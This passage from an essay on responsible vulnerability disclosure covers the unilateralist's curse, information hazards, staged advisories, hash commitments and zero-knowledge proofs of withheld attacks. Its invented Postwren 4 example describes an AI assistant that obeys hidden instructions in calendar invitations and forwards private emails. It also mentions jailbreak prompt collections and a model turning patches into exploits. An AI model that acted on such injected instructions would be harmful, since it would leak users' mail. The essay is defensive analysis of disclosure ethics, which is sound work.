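Intention also matters. Kohno and colleagues imagine researchers who want to study stolen records to find out whether an AI job-matching system is biased. The applicants in those records have asked for every copy to be deleted. A consequentialist would study the data because many future applicants would benefit, but a Kantian would refuse because the study uses the victims merely as a means to help others.

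The same objection applies to a finder who releases an exploit so that attacks will force the vendor to act, because his plan depends on strangers getting hurt. Mindgard's plan didn't depend on attacks, because bad publicity was enough to pressure Cursor and the warning helped users directly. Attacks would have been an unwanted side effect. Risking them can still be wrong, but it is easier to justify than relying on them.

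Finders sometimes reply that attackers could have found the information anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* helps explain why this isn't always a good excuse. Bostrom distinguishes the hazard of spreading detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, from the hazard of spreading a general idea. He adds a third kind, the attention hazard, in which someone makes known information more dangerous by pointing to it. Langflow's code was public, but attackers could learn from its advisory which part to read. A newspaper would create the same hazard if it singled out the most promising of many published ideas for a weapon.

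### The unilateralist's curse

When several people know about the same flaw, the one who thinks publication is safest decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that publishing a flaw would do more harm than good, and that ten finders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So even if none of them is selfish or reckless, there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

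Auctions have a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had kept it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping nuclear policy away from public scrutiny, and that this harm outweighed the help they might give to other countries.

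"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when several people could each publish alone, each should become less willing to do so. They can discuss the decision or defer to the group's judgment. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger reasons before acting. In one example, someone who was the only person able to publish would do so whenever the estimated benefit was above zero. With two people the threshold should rise to 0.54, and with four to 1, measured in units of the typical error in the estimate.

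The principle is harder to apply to vulnerabilities than to the bomb. A finder usually doesn't know how many others have found the flaw. If nobody else has published, others may have found the flaw and decided against publishing, may not have found it, or may be attackers who are quietly using it. Only a decision against publishing gives her a reason to doubt her own judgment. Other finders she knows of may also have signed agreements that forbid them to speak, in which case their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

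Finders can also all be wrong to stay silent. The 65% figure assumes that the ten finders err independently. If they all rely on the same source or follow the same professional custom, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case where they always agree, the chance that one of them publishes wrongly is 10%, the same as for a single finder. But if publication would do good, they may all stay silent for the same bad reason, such as a belief that the vendor is working on a fix when it has already closed the report. The silence of all ten is then no better evidence against publishing than the silence of one.

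Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one person can block something useful. Suppose ten vendors share a flaw and each can veto a warning that would do more good than harm. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is again a 65% chance that users get no warning. Bounty terms that require a vendor's written permission to publish give the vendor this kind of veto, and unlike the people in the model, the vendor has an interest in using it.

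*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. Many useful disclosures came from someone who ignored a cautious majority. This is a good objection to a general rule, but it is weaker for the most dangerous details. If one person wrongly withholds a warning, someone else can still publish it later, but nobody can withdraw the instructions for a weapon once they are published.

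A finder can reduce the problem without giving everyone a veto. Suppose each of the ten finders asks two independent people and follows the majority of the three. If each person has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the chance that any of the ten publishes by mistake falls from 65% to about 25%. The advisers must be able to keep the secret, and they shouldn't work for the vendor or for the finder's own company. Asking them won't help if they make the same mistakes as the finder.

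## What to leave out, and whether leaving it out works

The case for warning users is usually much stronger than the case for publishing an attack, but most reports contain a lot of material that falls between a warning and an attack. The finder can decide separately whether to publish each part, cut it, delay it or show it to only a few people.

### From safest to most dangerous

The table lists ten common parts of a report, roughly in order of how much work each saves an attacker.

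| Part of the report | What users gain | What attackers gain | Usual time of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to watch for updates | Almost nothing | With the fix, or within days of the report to the vendor |
| Product and versions | They learn whether they are exposed | A target to study | With the fix, sometimes earlier |
| Consequences | They can judge how urgent the problem is | A hint that the flaw is worth finding | With the first public warning |
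| Mitigations | Protection before there is a fix | Sometimes a clue to the route in | With the first public warning |
| Type of flaw | Security teams can check similar products | A much narrower search | In the advisory, normally with the fix |
| Exact location | Engineers can check the fix and detect attacks | The place to start building an exploit | At once if the fix is open source, otherwise up to a month later |
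| Harmless demonstration | Proof of the claim and a test of the fix | A method that may need only a small change | After the fix or the deadline |
| Attack prompts | Researchers can test other models | An attack that takes no skill | After the vendor blocks them, often only as samples |
| Working exploit | Security teams can test their defences | A finished tool | Weeks after the fix, or never |
| Harmful output | Almost nothing | Help that no fix can take back | Never, if it could help someone build a weapon |

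Ordinary users get most of what they need from the first four rows, because they can switch off a feature without knowing why it is dangerous. The next three rows mainly help security teams, who then protect everyone else. Researchers need attack prompts to find out whether other models share a weakness, but they rarely need all of them, and Transluce holds some back to test the vendor's fix. The last row includes weapons instructions written by chatbots, which newspapers rightly leave out.

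How much more each row helps an attacker depends on the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) argues in its disclosure FAQ that its demonstration code rarely helps attackers, because the code usually covers one flaw in a chain of several and an attacker would still have to find and connect the rest. That is true of many flaws in phones and browsers. But the team also notes that some attackers wait for design flaws and logic errors that need little further work. Langflow's flaw could be exploited with a single web request, and in Cursor, knowing the type of flaw was enough to carry out the attack. Prompt injection is similar, because anyone who knows where an AI agent reads strangers' text can start writing instructions for it.

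Details that look harmless separately can also reveal more when combined. In April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described an unpatched flaw that Anthropic's model had found in a virtual machine monitor, a program that lets one computer run several simulated ones. They didn't name the product, but they said that companies use it in production, that its code is memory-safe (which normally prevents this kind of error), and that the flaw is in one of the operations where that protection doesn't apply. Few products fit the description, and an attacker can search their code for those operations. Anthropic might have told attackers less by naming the product and leaving out the type of flaw, and the product's users would have known that the warning applied to them.

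### One flaw, three notices

Suppose that Northfield, an invented research group, tests Postwren 4, an invented AI assistant that reads its user's email and calendar. Northfield discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, even from strangers, and can forward the user's emails without asking. It tells the vendor on 4 May and sets a deadline of 60 days. Within a week, it could publish this:

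> Northfield reported a security flaw in Postwren 4 to the vendor on 4 May and will publish the details on 3 July, whether or not there is a fix.

Attackers learn very little from this notice. Most users can't do much with it either, but a company that has bought Postwren for its staff can ask the vendor what is wrong, and the vendor can't later claim that nobody told it. A second version gives users something to do:

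> A stranger can make Postwren 4 send out a user's private emails without the user clicking on anything. Until there is a fix, turn off "Send without asking" in Settings. This stopped every attack in Northfield's tests of version 4.2.

Northfield could have told users to disconnect their calendars, which would also have worked, but that advice would have shown attackers where to look. When two mitigations protect users equally well, the finder should recommend the one that reveals less. The third version explains the flaw:

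> Postwren 4 treats text in calendar invitations as instructions from its user, even before the user accepts the invitation. On Northfield's own test account, hidden instructions made Postwren 4 forward a marked email in 41 of 50 attempts. Companies can protect their staff by blocking invitations from outside senders.

The third notice still leaves out the wording of the instructions, but a capable attacker could write their own in an afternoon. Northfield should therefore normally withhold it until there is a fix or the deadline passes. It would have good reason to publish earlier if attacks had already begun, or if customers were leaving the setting on because they believed the vendor's public denial of the flaw.

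### Delaying the details

Until November 2026, under its 90 + 30 rule, Project Zero held back the details for 30 days after a fix. If a vendor released a fix on day 20, the details came out on day 50. Willis (2021), who announced the rule, wrote that the team wanted vendors to produce fixes faster and more thoroughly, and users to install them sooner.

During the extra month the explanation stayed secret, but the patch was already public, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a patch into a working exploit without human help. Defenders can rarely spend as much time as attackers analyzing patches, so withholding the explanation hurts them more than it hurts attackers. Delay is more useful before a fix exists, because attackers then have no patch to compare with the old code.

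In July 2025 Project Zero also began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, listing the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notices are mainly for companies that build other vendors' code into their own products. When a chip maker fixes a driver, for example, phone owners remain exposed until the phone maker passes on the fix, and an early notice gives the phone maker a reason to ask the chip maker for it.

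Even these four facts can be useful to the public. On 3 November 2026, *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's list of these notices, contained six flaws still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's Android and Pixel products. Without the list, outsiders would have had trouble learning that Google was missing its own team's deadlines.

But the list also contained 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, and 25 of those were in Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes picture files. An attacker learns little from one such entry, but from 25 he can tell where an expert team keeps finding flaws, and he can set AI agents to search the same code. When many reports concern the same component, Project Zero could use a broader product name, such as "Apple operating systems", which would still tell customers that a fix was due.

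### Cuts agreed with the vendor

Sometimes the vendor and the finder negotiate over what to remove. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege studied a chip in the keys of many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. The car's immobiliser, an anti-theft device, stops the engine from starting unless it detects the chip. The researchers worked out the chip's secret cipher and found ways to recover the code stored in a key, which could help a thief imitate the key.

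They planned to present the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013, but Volkswagen sued. On 25 June, Mr Justice Birss of the High Court in London granted a preliminary injunction against publication, as The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reports. Verdult could only give a talk that left out the technical core. The paper appeared in August 2015, after the researchers agreed to remove one sentence. According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), the sentence described a component of the chip's calculations.

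Two years was a long time to wait for the removal of one sentence. In the 2015 abstract, the researchers still say that they publish the cipher and the authentication protocol "in full". Removing a sentence can protect people if attackers can't work out what it contained, but the researchers had already shown that outsiders could reverse-engineer the chip.

The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* points out that no simple update could replace the weak cipher, and argues that the injunction made no car safer. The delay would have been easier to defend if Volkswagen could have used it to fix the cars. The researchers did write, in a passage of the paper that SOLV quotes, that they understood there were now measures against two of the attacks, which had worked when the chip was badly configured.

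Accounts of when the researchers first gave notice range from May 2012 to May 2013, perhaps because some refer to when the chip's manufacturer was told and others to when Volkswagen was. If Volkswagen heard only in May 2013, it had about three months before the conference, which is very little time to deal with a flaw in cars already on the road. Volkswagen had good reason to ask for a delay, but much less reason to keep the warning from owners.

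Verdult and Garcia (2015) end *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* with precautions that knowledgeable owners can take themselves. If the researchers already had that advice in 2013, the two sides could have published it at once and argued about the technical part afterwards. But researchers under an injunction are in a weak position to insist on this. Readers also cannot easily tell whether a negotiated cut protects the public or mostly the company.

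### Restricted access

Some information is too dangerous to publish but useful to people who can be trusted with it. In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot orders for dangerous sequences. Working only on computers, the researchers used AI design tools to rewrite known toxins so that they looked different to the software but would probably still work. The software missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's makers about the problem, and most of them improved their products. The improved software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

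The paper gives the general method and the results, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign terms of use. IBBIS also divides the material into tiers, so it can give someone only the less sensitive parts.

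Before they published, Wittmann and colleagues arranged for a system to share the methods they left out. The US biosecurity board had failed to do this in the bird flu dispute because no agency was willing to run such a system.

The arrangement still relies on IBBIS to judge strangers' intentions. It might approve a well-prepared impostor or reject an honest researcher from a little-known laboratory. If one approved user leaks a file, restricting everyone else's access to it achieves nothing. Secrecy also protects the data only while others can't easily recreate them, and a skilled biologist with similar AI tools might produce comparable designs without applying for access.

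A similar system could work well for collections of jailbreak prompts, since few people besides rival vendors and academics need them to test other models.

### Publishing a digest now and the report later

A finder who keeps a report secret may later want to prove that she had it. She can do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown file from its digest or to create two files that share one. The finder can therefore commit herself to a report without showing it:

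1. She writes the report, m, and generates a long random number, r.
2. She joins the two and computes the digest c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. She publishes c and keeps both r and m secret.
4. When it is safe, she publishes r and m. Anyone can then compute H(r ‖ m) and check that the result equals c.

The random number stops attackers from testing guesses. Suppose Northfield hashed only the sentence "Postwren 4 obeys instructions in calendar invitations". An attacker could generate a million plausible sentences about Postwren, hash them all within seconds and look for a match. If Northfield added a random 256-bit number to the sentence before hashing it, the attacker would have to guess the number as well. Even with the right sentence, there would be 2^256 possibilities, far too many to try.

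In 2013, while the injunction was in force, the immobiliser researchers (Verdult and colleagues) posted a digest of their original paper to support what they called a "historical claim". The version they published two years later left out a sentence from the original, so its digest could not match. A finder who expects to make cuts should hash each part of the report separately.

Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so outsiders couldn't check most of the company's claims. Carlini and colleagues published 15 digests, with separate ones for written reports and proofs of concept. They promised to replace each digest with a link to the underlying document once the disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after telling the affected vendor or project.

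They don't mention adding a random number. This probably doesn't matter for a long technical report, because an attacker would have to guess every character. It could matter for a very short proof of concept, and adding one would have been easy.

A digest also doesn't show whether the file is any good. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind theirs "could be empty". Until the finder releases the file, readers have little reason to believe her except that a worthless file would embarrass her. A dishonest finder could also publish digests of 100 guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guarded against that suspicion by promising to release every document on its list. But Carlini and colleagues didn't give the date they reported each flaw, which they could have put beside its digest, so outsiders can't tell when the 135 days run out.

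### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a secret file has a certain property before anyone else sees it. For example, someone can prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A person who saw no difference would guess correctly half the time, and would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

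In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a way of breaking widely used cryptography with a future quantum computer using fewer computing resources. The case is a good test of the method, although the flaw was not in an AI system. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on zero-knowledge disclosure had mainly used flaws that were already public, whereas their attack was new.

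Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A Bitcoin owner, for example, signs payments with a private key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. An ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built one yet, and how soon somebody does depends partly on how large it has to be.

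Google's team had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time, while the other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but 70 million gates. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits were about 20 times as high.

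Babbush and colleagues wanted people to know these figures so that they would replace the vulnerable cryptography in time. They withheld the circuits because attackers might one day use them. They also worried that an alarming figure without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies even if it was wrong. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote that Google had discussed the matter with the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

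### How Google's proof worked

The proof covered point addition, the arithmetic that accounts for most of the attack's computation. Google wrote a public checker program that runs a secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The checker stops with an error if the circuit gives a wrong answer or exceeds the stated limits. An ordinary computer can run these tests because it can simulate every operation the circuits use.

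If Google had chosen the test inputs, it could have picked ones that its circuit handled correctly. To prevent this, the checker uses a hash function to generate the inputs from the circuit, so any change to the circuit produces a new set of tests. If a circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 1 in 2^130. Google couldn't realistically have made such a circuit pass by repeatedly making small changes and retesting it. A circuit that is wrong much less often could still pass, but the attack tolerates occasional errors.

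A program called SP1 then ran the checker and produced a short proof that the checker had finished without an error. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the circuit. Google also published the circuit's digest, so it can't substitute a different circuit later.

Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof covers only this one step. Estimates of the resources and physical qubits needed for the whole attack rest on further assumptions. Outsiders also can't look for mistakes or improvements in a circuit they can't see. Although the firm disliked how Google had delivered its warning, it was persuaded enough to advise its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. It reasoned that acting too early would do much less harm than acting too late.

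### A forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof. It passed Google's verification and appeared to describe a much better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the firm had no such circuit and had exploited errors in Google's checker.

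The checker didn't verify that every instruction in a circuit was one of the 18 permitted kinds. Trail of Bits found invalid instructions that made the checker perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The checker also let a circuit use the same qubit as both input and output, which made it possible to reset the qubit to zero at will. The gates of a real quantum computer must be reversible, so they can't erase information this way.

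Google corrected the errors, which didn't affect its scientific claims. But until then, someone who had only the proof couldn't have told Google's result from a forgery. A zero-knowledge proof reduces the need to trust the scientists, but it requires trusting the programmers who wrote the checker. Trail of Bits found the mistakes because Google had published the checker's code with good instructions. That code got a useful outside review within two weeks, while no outsider could review the circuits.

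### The secret lasts two months

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gives a full design with code. Its circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that Google's team had already published the main technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. The team knew that anyone who read its earlier work could work out the rest, and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

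Gidney thinks such secrecy would fail even without that clue. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and they search more confidently once they know a solution exists. If quantum computers able to run the attack already existed, criminals would also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

Gidney also mentioned that a public contest on point addition was starting as a direct result of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people used AI agents to design more efficient circuits for this step. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit, though the contest task was slightly easier. Long and colleagues then adapted the winning circuit for the full attack. The adapted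 version needed more resources, but still fewer qubits and gates than Google's.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google's low-qubit circuit (March) | 1,175 | About 2.7 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery (April) | 1,164 | 0 reported |
| Schrottenloher's low-qubit circuit (June) | 1,192 | About 2.4 million |
| Contest circuit, adapted for the full attack (July) | 1,162 | About 1.7 million |

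The rows aren't exactly comparable because the teams counted some resources differently. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote Google's paper, which announced the secret circuits, and later the contest paper, which publicly reported better ones.

### What the withholding bought

Google kept the details from attackers for about two months. No attacker is known to have had a quantum computer that could run the circuits during that time, and the secrecy could only have protected people if it had lasted until somebody built one. Google aims to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography in 2029, and many other organisations will probably take longer, so keeping the details secret only until June 2026 gave almost no protection.

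Withholding the circuits had some drawbacks. For two months, other researchers could not check or build on them, and the announcement may have sped up work on the attack. The second drawback is uncertain, because publishing the circuits would also have attracted competitors, who could have started from Google's best design.

The proof did more good than withholding the circuits did. It gave people better evidence for an alarming estimate than Google's word alone, and some acted on it. But the circuits themselves would have been stronger evidence, and Gidney now concludes, "We should just publish openly."

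Ivezic (2026) goes further in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, arguing that it is a contradiction to hide a design while publishing the resources needed to run it. That is too strong as a general rule. The secret lasted two months, which is longer than many vendors need to release a patch, so the same delay for an ordinary software flaw could protect many people.

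Zero-knowledge proofs would be hard to use for most flaws in AI models because they need a program to check whether an attack worked. This may be feasible for some ordinary software bugs, where the program might check whether an attacker's command ran. For a jailbreak, it would have to run the vendor's model, which outsiders usually don't have, and then determine whether the answer was dangerous. A private test by an independent expert, which Shane Jones could have used, is simpler and can also show how serious the flaw is.
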